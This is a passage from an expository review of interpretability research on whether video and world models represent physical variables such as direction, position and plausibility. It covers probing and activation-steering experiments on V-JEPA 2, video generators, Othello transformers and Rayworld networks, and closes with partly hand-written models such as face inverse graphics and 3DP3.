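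An experiment on the network's attention gives better evidence. In attention, each patch gathers information from other patches, weighting some more than others. Some attention units in the zone concentrate on patches that are close in space and time. Joseph and colleagues set the weights on nearby patches to zero in the zone's layers, rescaled the remaining weights and ran the probes again. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means prediction no better than always guessing the average.

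| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | Recognising photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Local attention matters for both direction and plausibility, but hardly matters for photographs. Joseph and colleagues take this as a sign that the first two tasks share a computation without sharing variables. But the changes in the last two rows affect those tasks differently. Removing attention across three time steps reduced accuracy on plausibility almost to chance, while direction stayed fairly readable. The combined change made direction nearly unreadable but left plausibility above chance. The network can apparently lose most of its information about direction and still retain some about plausibility,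 which is hard to explain if plausibility depends entirely on direction.

### Turning the ball inside the encoder

Near the end of the zone, most units in the network respond to the direction of motion roughly according to

activity = a + b cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the ball's direction and θ₀ is the direction the unit responds to most strongly. The units' preferred directions cover the whole circle. Neurons in motion-sensitive areas of the primate brain encode direction in a similar way. Neuroscientists call this a population code because the activity of many cells together represents the direction.

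Joseph and colleagues counted the dimensions each variable occupied by training a probe, removing the axes it used, and training another on what was left, until the probes could recover almost nothing. Direction took up about 40 to 50 dimensions in the zone and as many as 80 near the output. Plausibility took up about 20.

They then tried to steer the network, that is, to change its activity so that it represents a chosen direction. Changing the activity along a single probe's axes left an average error of more than 80 degrees, while changing it along all the probes' axes brought the error below 0.5 degrees. The second figure probably understates the error, because the procedure computes the activity that would make those same probes give the desired answer. In a stricter test, the researchers read the result with a new probe trained on different videos. Steering with 20 probes reduced the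 new probe's error from 82.9 degrees to 11.9, which shows that the change was not limited to the probes used for steering.

Redundancy could explain why so many dimensions had to change together. Suppose twenty pairs of numbers in a network each record a ball's direction as 0 degrees, and a probe adds the pairs as vectors. Turning one pair to 90 degrees moves the sum by only about 3 degrees. Turning ten moves it to 45 degrees, and all twenty must turn for it to reach 90. The network would then have one simple variable, stored in twenty copies. Joseph and colleagues found signs of such redundancy, since their successive probes seemed to come in matching pairs, like the sine and cosine of one angle.

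### Five predictions

Joseph and colleagues compare their results with five things one might expect of a physics engine:

| What one would expect of a physics engine | What the encoders showed |
|---|---|
| Acceleration comes from an earlier estimate of velocity | Acceleration was decodable as early as velocity |
| Motion has horizontal and vertical components | Speed and direction appeared at different depths |
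| Different tasks share the same variables | Direction and plausibility overlapped no more than by chance |
| A few numbers hold each variable | Direction took up dozens of dimensions |
| Each object has its own place in the representation | After the jump, patches across the image carried the ball's direction |

They conclude that the networks use distributed representations suited to particular tasks, and that this favours the shortcut view of intuitive physics. All five results support the same conclusion, but several would not rule out a physics engine even if they were beyond doubt.

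The result on acceleration is the weakest. In the videos for this test, every ball started at rest and every clip had the same length, so a ball's average speed was exactly proportional to its acceleration. A probe that read only speed would have seemed to read acceleration. The prediction also fits a system that estimates motion from video better than it fits a physics engine, which typically computes acceleration from forces and then updates velocity.

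The second prediction depends on a choice of coordinates. A velocity of 4 metres per second to the right and 3 upwards is the same as a speed of 5 metres per second at about 37 degrees above the horizontal, and a physics engine could use either description. As for the last prediction, the videos contained only one ball, so the network did not need to record which object a direction belonged to.

The prediction about compact variables confuses two of Marr's levels. Battaglia and colleagues' theory describes what people represent and roughly how they use it, not how neurons store each quantity. If human brains simulate physics, they presumably store velocities in population codes too, since their motion areas seem to use such codes. These codes are also quite easy to interpret, because one can multiply each unit's activity by an arrow in its preferred direction and add up the arrows to get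 the encoded direction. Direction in V-JEPA 2 therefore comes close to passing the readable-state test, even though no single unit represents it.

A physics engine also needs rules that turn one state into the next, and none of the five predictions tests for those rules. Joseph and colleagues examined the encoder, not V-JEPA 2's predictor. A network could represent velocities as separate variables and never use them to simulate anything, or it could simulate well with a population code that mixes variables together.

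The evidence from steering has a further limit, because neither encoder produces a video in which anyone could check the result, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out for models like V-JEPA. Joseph and colleagues could show that another probe read the new direction, but not that the ball would now roll that way. (A comparison with a simulator's output would be stricter still.)

The study makes it unlikely that these encoders store each physical quantity in one or two dedicated numbers. It provides much less evidence about whether they represent such quantities at all. It provides almost no evidence about people, because it did not compare the networks' mistakes with human ones.

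### One vector and a circular test

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that steering takes dozens of dimensions. Alam used a single vector to change a small 12-layer VideoMAE's apparent classification of videos as possible or impossible. Alam trained a linear probe to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos and used its weights as a "concept activation vector", an axis that is supposed to represent a concept. Adding five units of this vector to every patch raised the probability of "impossible" to nearly 1 for all 72 test videos, and subtracting it lowered the probability to nearly 0.

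At the layer where the probe reads the activity, this had to happen. The probe's score for activity h is w·h + b, and the steering vector is w divided by its own length, ‖w‖. Adding α units of it gives

w·(h + αw/‖w‖) + b = w·h + b + α‖w‖

The score must therefore rise, and a large enough α will make the probe classify any video as impossible. This holds for any linear probe, even one that has learned nothing about physics.

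Alam also added the vector at each of the other layers. The probe's verdict changed on a quarter of the videos when the vector was added at any layer from 0 to 5, and on none when it was added at layers 6 to 11. The probe used activity from layer 5, which a change at a later layer cannot affect, so the drop after layer 5 does not support Alam's interpretation that the network represents plausibility around that layer. The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative because they show that the change survived several layers of processing, but they do not show that it altered the network's predictions.

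The probe was not very good. Its accuracy was 69.8% at the first layer and peaked at 70.1% at layer 5, with no jump like the one in V-JEPA 2. Before any steering, it classified about three quarters of the test videos as impossible, although only half were. This explains why adding the vector changed only a quarter of the classifications.

The two studies do not really conflict, since Joseph and colleagues steered direction and Alam steered plausibility, in different networks. Alam found that plausibility took up only two or three dimensions, compared with about 20 for direction. However, Alam's probe started at only 70% accuracy, so a small drop would bring it to chance, and the lower count may reflect a weak signal rather than a compact variable.

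### Networks that generate video

Video generators avoid one of these problems because they produce pictures that people can check. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. They usually work on a compressed version of the video, which a separate autoencoder turns back into pixels.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three such models: WAN, CogVideoX and LTX. To see how a generator would represent an existing video, they ran its denoising steps backwards, from the clean video to noise, and recorded its activity. Linear probes on this activity could distinguish possible from impossible events. The probes averaged 81.3% accuracy for WAN over two sets of test videos, compared with 71.4% for the large V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video scored 50%, so the autoencoder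 had not already made the difference easy to read.

The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less decisive than it looks. The averages appear to include every layer, which lowers V-JEPA 2's average because the first third of its layers score near chance. WAN's best layer scored 88.9%, within the range that Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2's layers after the jump.

The generators resemble the encoders in that plausibility was hardest to read from their earliest layers. Esmati and colleagues see this as consistent with the emergence zone, but the match is loose because WAN's best layer was the 22nd of 30, much deeper than a third of the way through. Probes could also read a ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 or more.

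Esmati and colleagues then added noise to one layer at a time while each model generated a video, and used their probes to measure whether the result looked less plausible. In WAN, plausibility was most sensitive to noise in roughly the third to fifth layers, but it was easiest to read from other layers. So the layers where a probe works best are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the output. However, noise in an early layer could also spoil a video in ways unrelated to physics, which might still lower the plausibility score from the probes.

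Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, got a different ranking of encoders and generators. On pairs of similar videos, where a model scored only if the probe judged both correctly, the order depended on the probe:

| Model | Linear probe | Probe that can compare patches over time |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 91.9% |
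| LTX-Video (a generator) | 50.2% | 83.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The generator did best with a linear probe and worst with the more powerful one. This may partly reconcile the two studies, because Esmati and colleagues used linear probes. A powerful probe can compute some of the answer itself, so its higher scores do not measure only how much physics a network has learned.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that video generators contain physical variables, in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*. They used a simulator to make videos of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects, so they knew every quantity exactly. They added noise to the videos and recorded the activity of three large generators as the generators removed it. Linear probes could read speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity from this activity, although one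 model needed a less noisy input than the others. At a single time step, probes predicted gravity poorly from the compressed video (an R² of 0.07 to 0.12) but much better from the network's activity (0.41 to 0.81). The generators had therefore combined information from different moments to represent gravity.

The generators also stored this information near the object. Probes read it more accurately from the 1% to 2% of patches around a ball than from an average over the whole scene, and distant patches contained little of it. This looks more like the separate place for each object that Joseph and colleagues failed to find in their encoders. Once the researchers rescaled the readings, the probes for two of the three generators also worked well on scenes with a can instead of a ball or with a different background. The probes for the third, Open-Sora, did poorly on these scenes, although they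 had mostly worked well on the original ones.

Kneifl and colleagues also observed the effect of steering on generated videos. They selected random starting points from which a generator would show a ball rolling left, then pushed the generator's activity towards "right" with a separate vector for each patch. This made all three generators show the ball rolling right more often than a written prompt asking for it did. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right. Using the same vector for every patch did not work, which fits the difficulty Joseph and colleagues had with a single probe.

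Even so, the generators do not reliably follow the laws of physics. Benchmarks such as the one in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) test this by having a model continue a video of a physical experiment and assessing the result. These tests have problems too. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) refined 57.6% of that benchmark's samples, and the ranking of six models changed. But poor measurement is unlikely to explain all the failures, since they also appear on several other benchmarks.

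A video model can contain readable physical states and still generate a faulty video. For example, it could represent a ball's speed before and after a collision but get the relation between them wrong. Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes read physical states but do not test the laws that connect them. They also steered only the choice between left and right. For other quantities, they had too few videos to train accurate probes with a separate vector for each patch, and the simpler probes that read those quantities well did not work for steering.

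## Can the state of a learned model be set like that of a simulator?

A user of a physics simulator can set a ball's position and speed to any values, and the next frame will show the result. Kneifl and colleagues could steer their video generators only between left and right, although they could read several other quantities with probes. Being able to read a variable doesn't guarantee being able to set it, and experiments on much smaller networks show how much the two abilities can differ.

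### Information that a network holds but does not use

Suppose a network stores a disc's position in two numbers, p and q, and computes its output from q alone. When both are 3, a probe that reads p gives the right answer. If someone sets p to 5, the probe outputs 5, but the network still draws the disc at 3. A probe can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for a word's part of speech that relies on how common the word is.

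Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer network that counts shapes in an image. They found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could decode and what affected the network's answer. To test for an effect, they copied the activity at one patch from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activity had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, but copying one object's activity from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held for 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one network.

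*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activity into many separate features and reports a similar gap. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Changing a variable gives stronger evidence than reading it, if researchers check the new output against what the world would have produced after the same change. This check is easy in board games because the rules determine the right answer.

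### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The network never received the state of the board as input, but its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

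A probe with one hidden layer could read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The researchers then adjusted the activity until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. Editing worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach.

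Linear probes had failed in that study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Ownership in this sense switches every turn, so working out a disc's colour means combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. A linear probe for ownership was up to 99.6% accurate, and adding one vector to the activity at each layer was enough to flip a disc, reducing the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

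Even in Othello, the layers where probes read the board best are not always good places to edit it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that probes did best in the last few layers, although edits to the last two had no effect on the predicted move. Probes could also read the board from a one-layer network that did not use it. But an editable board can be shared between versions of the game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports that, in single networks trained on two versions, a probe from one version could edit boards of the other almost as well as a probe trained on that version.

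### Two worlds with known answers

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) asked what makes a variable editable. They kept the network and its training the same and changed the world it learned to predict. Each network was an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters, trained only to predict the next observation.

One group of worlds consisted of Othello and three simpler games. One of the simpler games keeps Othello's placement rule but doesn't flip trapped discs. Every game played this way fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so each square can only hold one colour. The other two let a player place a disc next to any of their own, one with flipping and one without. An edit changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves.

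The other group, called Rayworld, is closer to vision. Two discs move across a flat area in straight lines at constant speed. An observer at one end sends out a fan of 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. A frame is a row of these 128 numbers. It shows depth only indirectly, because a nearby disc covers more rays than a distant one. The simulator's state has eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc. An edit moved one disc to a random free position without changing its velocity. Some versions used larger discs and only 16, 8 or 5 rays.

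### Three ways to write a state

Write z for the network's activity at one layer, a list of 512 numbers, and s\* for the simulator state that the user wants. Probe inversion starts from a linear probe, f(z) = Wz + b, and sets

z\* = z + α W⁺(s\* − f(z))

W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts a desired change in the probe's reading into the smallest change in activity that produces it. If the probe computes position as twice the first number in z, raising the reading from 4 to 6 means adding 1 to that number. When the step size α is 1, the probe reads exactly s\* after the edit. This is guaranteed, as it was for Alam's steering vector, so only the network's output can show whether the edit worked.

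Gradient steering uses a probe with a hidden layer and takes 100 small steps of size η:

z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), s\*)

Each step moves the activity in the direction that most quickly reduces L, the gap between the probe's output and the target. The method edits the activity at a starting layer and again at every later layer.

The inverse map works in the opposite direction from a probe:

z\* = g(s\*)

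Here g is a small neural network trained to predict activity from the simulator's state. Its output replaces the activity at one layer, and the remaining layers compute a prediction from it. Brodjian and colleagues fitted all three methods to ordinary pairs of activity and simulator state, without any examples of successful edits.

They scored the results by making the same edit in the simulator and comparing the next observations. The Edit Index covers only the rays or squares that the edit should change:

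Edit Index = (d_unedited − d_edited) / (d_unedited + d_edited)

The two distances run from the network's new prediction to what the simulator shows without the edit and with it. A score of −1 means that the prediction still matches the unedited world, and +1 means that it matches the edited one. The Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, because an edit might move a disc correctly and spoil everything else:

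Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error before the edit)

Both errors are measured against the edited world. A method succeeds if its index reaches 0.4 and its fidelity reaches 0.25. The prediction is about 2.3 times as close to the edited world as to the unedited one at an index of 0.4, and nine times as close at 0.8.

### A perfect probe and no working edit

The table gives the average Edit Index over 1,000 edits for each world, at the best layer and step size for each method. Every result with a score above 0.4 also met the fidelity criterion. A probe score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the probe does no better than a guess that ignores the network.

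| World | Linear probe score | Probe inversion | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
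| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

With standard placement and no flipping, the probe decodes the board perfectly, but every edit fails. The perfect score means little, because a probe on an untrained network gets it too. Each square can hold only one colour, so the probe needs only information about which squares are full and whose turn it is. The edit sets a square to the colour it never holds. The training games never show what follows from such a position, and the network doesn't need to store colour separately from location, so it would have been surprising if any edit had worked.

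The game with adjacent placement and no flipping is more puzzling, because its legal moves do depend on colour. An inverse map fitted only to activity from move 20 scored +0.86 on the same edits, although it failed whenever the other player was about to move. The ordinary inverse map scored +0.88 when the edit swapped the colours of two discs and produced a board that a real game could reach. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that each simplification of the rules makes the board less editable, which fits the table. But this network's board can be set under some conditions, so a failed edit may reflect the method as much as the network.

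In standard Rayworld, probe inversion made the probe's output match the disc's new position exactly but barely changed the predicted frame. Here too, the probe scores overstate what the network learned. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.973 on the trained network, 0.945 on an untrained one and 0.885 on the raw frames, so most of the readable position was already in the input. The inverse map worked, so some activity that makes the network draw the disc in its new place must exist, but the probes did not identify it.

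### A half-finished picture

The activity that the inverse map produces seems to represent something closer to a picture than to a position. Brodjian and colleagues took the activity at each layer of the Rayworld network and passed it directly to the output layer. A rough version of the next frame had appeared by the third layer and most of it by the fifth, which is roughly where the inverse map began to work well. They suggest that the network shifts its recent frames and gradually refines the result, without first computing where the discs are on the floor. If so, the inverse map could work by approximating the unfinished frame. It worked while accounting for only 34% of the variance in the activity, so much of the rest probably has little effect on the prediction.

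In the Othello network, by contrast, edits worked best around the fourth and fifth layers, where the network appears to have condensed the list of moves into a representation of the board. Removing the last two layers' access to earlier moves hardly affected the network's predictions, but removing it from the fifth layer onwards clearly made them worse.

Steering in Rayworld also improved when the probe's target described the picture. Brodjian and colleagues sorted disc positions into bins by which rays a disc would light. With these bins and five rays, probe inversion scored +0.51 and gradient steering +0.60. Part of the benefit came from using categories at all, since evenly spaced bins on the floor also helped gradient steering in the eight-ray version. As in Othello, though, probes gave more control when their variables matched how the network represented the world.

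Several controls tested whether the inverse map's results had a trivial explanation. Averaging the activity from the ten most similar training examples scored only +0.33 in standard Rayworld, so the map had not simply memorised its data. Replacing the last input frame with the correct edited one scored −0.09, and it took three replaced frames to match the map. However, a small network that drew the next frame directly from the simulator's state, without using the transformer, scored +0.61, against +0.59 for the inverse map, with the same fidelity. Brodjian and colleagues note that this network's error is about ten times the theoretical minimum, while the transformer's is about 1.3 times, but the transformer's figure is for ordinary predictions. The edit scores do not yet show a benefit from sending the simulator's state through the learned model instead of drawing the frame directly.

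### The smallest summary that predicts the future

Brodjian and colleagues explain these results with a concept from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. For example, a simulator might start at 0 and cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a lamp that is on when the count is even and off when it is odd. The simulator has four states, but someone who sees only the lamp can predict it perfectly by remembering whether it is on. A network trained on the lamp would not need to distinguish 0 from 2, and nobody could reliably set it to one rather than the other.

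The lamp's two states are its causal states. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows:

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u

The letter u stands for future inputs from outside, such as a change of viewpoint. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* that grouping histories in this way gives the smallest representation that predicts as well as possible. *Causal blankets* (2020) points out that, despite the name "causal states", these states are guaranteed to support claims about what would happen under an intervention only if the system is fully observed.

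The simulator's state always contains enough information to predict the future, so the causal state is never more detailed and can be coarser. When it is coarser, a model can predict perfectly without keeping everything in the simulator's state. This happens in the checkerboard game, where colour adds nothing to the prediction once the location is known.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that networks drop unneeded distinctions. They retrained Othello networks on small new tasks and found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained one to output the board, its answer often had some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the true board. Grouping boards by their legal moves is even coarser than grouping them by causal state, since two boards with the same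 legal moves now may have different ones later. A transformer can do without the finer distinctions because it rereads the whole list of moves at every step and only has to predict the next one.

The explanation fits Rayworld less well, and Brodjian and colleagues offer it there as a hypothesis. In one version, they shaded each disc like a dome, so that a tiny movement changed the brightness of every ray it lit. Different positions then produce different frames, which leaves little for the causal state to merge. A linear probe scored 0.962, but probe inversion still scored only −0.09. The theory specifies which distinctions a network must keep, but not whether it keeps them as coordinates or as pictures. Similarly, training data alone could not fix the axes of a learned model. In Rayworld, the format seems to be at least as much of an obstacle as missing information.

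### Drawing from a viewpoint not yet known

The theory suggests how to make a network keep more information. Suppose there is a button beside the lamp, and pressing it rings a bell only when the count is 0. Counts of 0 and 2 now have different possible futures, so a good predictor has to tell them apart even if nobody presses the button next.

Brodjian and colleagues did the equivalent in Rayworld by drawing every frame from a different viewpoint. The network had to process the current frame before it received the next viewpoint, then draw the next frame using only the activity it had already computed, so that activity had to serve any viewpoint. In the eight-ray version, the score for probe inversion on ordinary positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and for gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42, so both now succeeded. With 128 rays, probe inversion rose from −0.02 to +0.20, which is still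 a failure.

When the network had access to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the benefit vanished and probe inversion scored −0.79. The theory predicts this, because the network could then delay its computation until it had the viewpoint. However, the successful version differed from the original in both its unknown viewpoint and its bottleneck, through which all information had to flow. Brodjian and colleagues do not report a network with the same bottleneck and a fixed viewpoint, so the bottleneck itself may account for part of the benefit.

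All these networks share one architecture and are tiny by current standards. Two discs seen as a row of brightness values are also much simpler than video of a street, and the edits had to work for only one step.

### Edits that last

An edit to a simulator's state carries forward to later frames, but a transformer rereads its history for each new frame, so an edit may not last. In a test on 32 Rayworld cases, a single edit with the inverse map scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 on the one after. By then the network was reading a history in which the disc had followed its old path, with one odd frame at the end. Brodjian and colleagues got edits to last by rewriting that history. They ran the edited world backwards, used the inverse map to make the network draw each earlier frame, and let it continue from there. This method requires exactly reversible motion, and the redrawn frames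 slowly drift from the correct ones.

A recurrent network, which passes its state from each step to the next, avoids the problem. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied one with a state of 192 numbers. It learned to predict the motion of two colliding objects from noisy measurements of their positions and velocities, not from images. Liu and Chen wanted to change one object's velocity once and have the network continue correctly for 12 steps without further help.

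To find the edit, they compared the network's state in pairs of runs that were identical until one object's velocity changed. They extracted the main directions in which the states differed, and fitted a simple formula that set how far to move the state along each one, given the current scene and the requested change. Four directions were enough, but one or two were too few. Three were not tested. They then applied the procedure, unchanged, to three newly trained networks. The edit passed on two of them. On the third, it passed in scenes with collisions but met all the criteria in only 71% of scenes without them, short of the required 80%. Random changes of the same size failed on all three networks. The four directions also worked for changing an object's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although the formula had been fitted only to single changes.

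However, Liu and Chen estimate that only about 2% to 3% of the edit's effect remained within the four directions after one step, while the rest had spread through the whole state. The network therefore does not keep its velocities in four separate numbers. The four directions can be used to change the state, but they need not correspond to named velocities.

Edits to position passed the basic test of accuracy but failed a stricter check that compared them with controls. The predicted paths also passed the basic test after a random edit or no edit, and the paths predicted after editing the wrong object could not be distinguished from those predicted after editing the right one.

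The two studies also used different kinds of data. Brodjian and colleagues trained their networks and fitted their editing methods on ordinary sequences only. Liu and Chen also trained their main networks on simulated trajectories in which a velocity had suddenly changed, and their method for finding the four directions needs matched pairs of such trajectories. They trained other networks on ordinary trajectories alone. Those networks could often continue a trajectory correctly when given the altered velocities as input, but Liu and Chen did not test the four-direction edit on them.

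## Can a model be partly written, partly learned and still readable?

The Rayworld networks were hard to edit because training determined how they stored a disc's position. A designer can instead fix the meaning of some variables in advance and let training supply the rest. Williams, who argues for separate variables for each object, recommends this mixture, using neural networks for particular jobs inside a structured model rather than as "one big black box". How much of the model a person can read depends on which parts the designer writes and whether the learned parts can bypass them.

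### A written face renderer and a learned inverse

Ilker Yildirim, who later led the study of cloth-covered objects, had already built such a mixture for faces. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing* (Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues, 2020), the generative model is a graphics program that picks a face's shape and texture, a lighting direction and a head pose. From these it computes two maps of the face as seen by the viewer, one of surface directions and one of surface colours, then shades the face and places it on a background. Shape and texture take 200 numbers each, derived from laser scans of 200 heads. Some of these numbers have an obvious effect, such as moving the eyes apart, but others don't.

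The inference algorithm is a neural network. The researchers generated faces with the program, so they knew the settings behind every image, and trained the network to recover those settings in a single pass. The network did at least as well as a random search that took hundreds of steps.

This model's state and rules are readable, but its inference is harder to follow because nobody assigned meanings to the network's middle layers. Yildirim and colleagues looked for meanings by comparing the layers with recordings from three stages of face processing in the brains of macaques that saw 25 people in seven head poses each. Neurons in the first stage respond mainly to pose. Those in the second respond alike to mirror-image poses, such as the same face turned left and right. Those in the third respond to the person's identity, whatever the pose.

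Three successive layers of the network showed the same progression. The researchers summarised each stage by how strongly it followed pose, mirror symmetry and identity. These summaries correlated at 0.96 between network and brain, compared with 0.36 for a network trained to recognise people. The 0.96 is weaker evidence than it seems, because three measures at three stages give only nine pairs of numbers. In a more convincing comparison, which used every pair of images, each layer matched its corresponding brain area best, whereas no layer of the recognition network matched the second brain area better than the others.

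Comparing the stages with the written program also suggested what they might represent. The maps of surface direction and colour accounted for the first stage better than the face image did (p < 0.001), and the third stage fits the program's shape and texture variables. The second stage corresponds to nothing in the program. Yildirim and colleagues think it may just be a step needed to convert the surface maps into the shape and texture variables. They call models like theirs "semi-interpretable".

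Mirror symmetry alone is weak evidence that the brain inverts a renderer. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* points out that a simple statistical summary of face images can produce it too. However, Yildirim and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with the same inference architecture but a learned decoder, and these did not reproduce the full pattern.

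Named variables also helped to explain people's judgements. In three experiments, participants decided whether two images showed the same person. The second image was an ordinary rendering, a grey sculpture without skin colour, or a flat texture with a distorted shape. Because the network outputs shape and texture separately, the researchers could set their relative weight to make the model most accurate. The weight on shape was 0.73 for ordinary faces, 0.98 for sculptures and 0.43 for distorted ones. The model's similarity scores correlated with people's answers at 0.71, 0.62 and 0.55 respectively. A recognition network did about as well on ordinary faces but significantly worse on the other two kinds.

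The network also reproduced the hollow-face illusion, in which a mask seen from the inside looks like a normal face lit from the wrong direction. Its training data contained no hollow faces. We can explain this using the written variables. The program generates only faces that bulge outwards, so the network has to attribute the odd shading to the light.

The renderer that gives the variables their meaning also limits what the model can represent. This renderer works best for neutral, mostly uncovered faces, and the same program generated the test faces in the matching experiments. A similar limit may explain why the inverse-rendering network that Guo and colleagues tested did well on synthetic faces but fell behind on photorealistic ones.

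### Scenes as programs

A face program always draws one face, but a scene can contain any number of objects in many arrangements. Probabilistic programs, which are ordinary code with random choices, can handle this variation. Running one generates a scene, and inference means finding the choices that would explain an image.

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) presents such a program for objects on a table, seen by a camera that also measures depth. The program selects whether each object lies flat on another object or has its own position, then places the objects and renders the depths. N objects have (N + 1)^(N − 1) possible patterns of support, or 16 for three objects and 1,296 for five. The likelihood assumes that each measured point is either close to a rendered point or a stray reading that could be anywhere, so a few bad measurements can't rule out a good explanation.

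The model learns each object's shape from five depth images and represents it as a block of small cubes that may be full or empty. For real photographs, a neural network called DenseFusion first guesses each object's position. A search then improves that guess by moving objects or changing which object rests on which. The result includes statements such as "the clamp lies flat on the box", which anyone can check against the picture.

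For 17 of 21 household objects in real images, the full system located the object to within half a centimetre more often than DenseFusion did. The table shows some of the largest gains and two of the three losses.

| Object | Full 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contacts | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 93% | 87% | 50% |
| Scissors | 75% | 69% | 20% |
| Large clamp | 68% | 64% | 25% |
| Mug | 89% | 89% | 92% |
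| Coffee can | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Most of 3DP3's improvement over DenseFusion remained when it did not model contact between objects, so the improvement came mainly from rendering the scene and comparing it with the measurements. With a tolerance of two centimetres, the two systems had nearly equal accuracy for most objects. 3DP3 was also given the identities of the objects present, and it ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion. Its hand-written physics is incomplete because it allows solid objects to pass through each other.

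A newer model from some of the same researchers doesn't need to know the objects in advance. Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatter*, describe moving matter as particles, which are small blobs, grouped into clusters that move roughly as rigid bodies. The expected velocity of a particle is

velocity = t + (R − I)(particle position − cluster centre)

Here t is the cluster's shift from one frame to the next, R is its rotation, and I stands for no rotation. If the cluster slides 1 centimetre to the right without turning, the second term is zero and every particle should move 1 centimetre to the right. If it turns, particles far from the centre should move further. Each particle's velocity can differ somewhat from the expected value, so the model can track objects that bend.

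Li, Dasgupta and colleagues report that GenMatter groups moving dots much as people do, and is uncertain about displays on which people disagree. It also finds camouflaged objects from their rotation and tracks deforming objects in ordinary video about as well as networks trained for that task. The written part needs no training, but for video it relies on pretrained networks to estimate depth and the motion of each pixel. A person can read which particles the model groups and how each group moves. If the grouping is wrong because a network misjudged the motion, the written model takes that error as data and contains no explanation of it.

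### When a flexible part does the named part's work

In *Infer3D*, Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) wrote the renderer and the camera by hand and left the contents of the scene to two trained networks. The first network turns a code into an ordinary-looking picture of an object, and the second turns that picture into a three-dimensional shape. A search adjusts the code and the camera until the rendered view matches the photograph, but of these two only the camera's position is readable.

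The second network is there partly to keep the search from returning a flat shape for a solid object. In a photograph from a single viewpoint, a mug and a flat cut-out painted to look like one are identical. If the search can paint surfaces without restriction, it may return the cut-out. The variable called "shape" would then describe a flat sheet, while the paint carried the information about the mug's actual shape. Keeping the second network fixed restricts the search to shapes like those in that network's training data.

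The same thing can happen whenever a flexible learned part can produce what a named variable was meant to explain. Suppose a model of hearing explains how far the sound level in one frequency band is from its average, x, as

x = n + u

where n is the contribution of a whistle and u is a learned remainder for everything else. Both have bell-shaped priors centred on zero. The best estimate of the whistle's contribution is

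n = x × var(n) / (var(n) + var(u))

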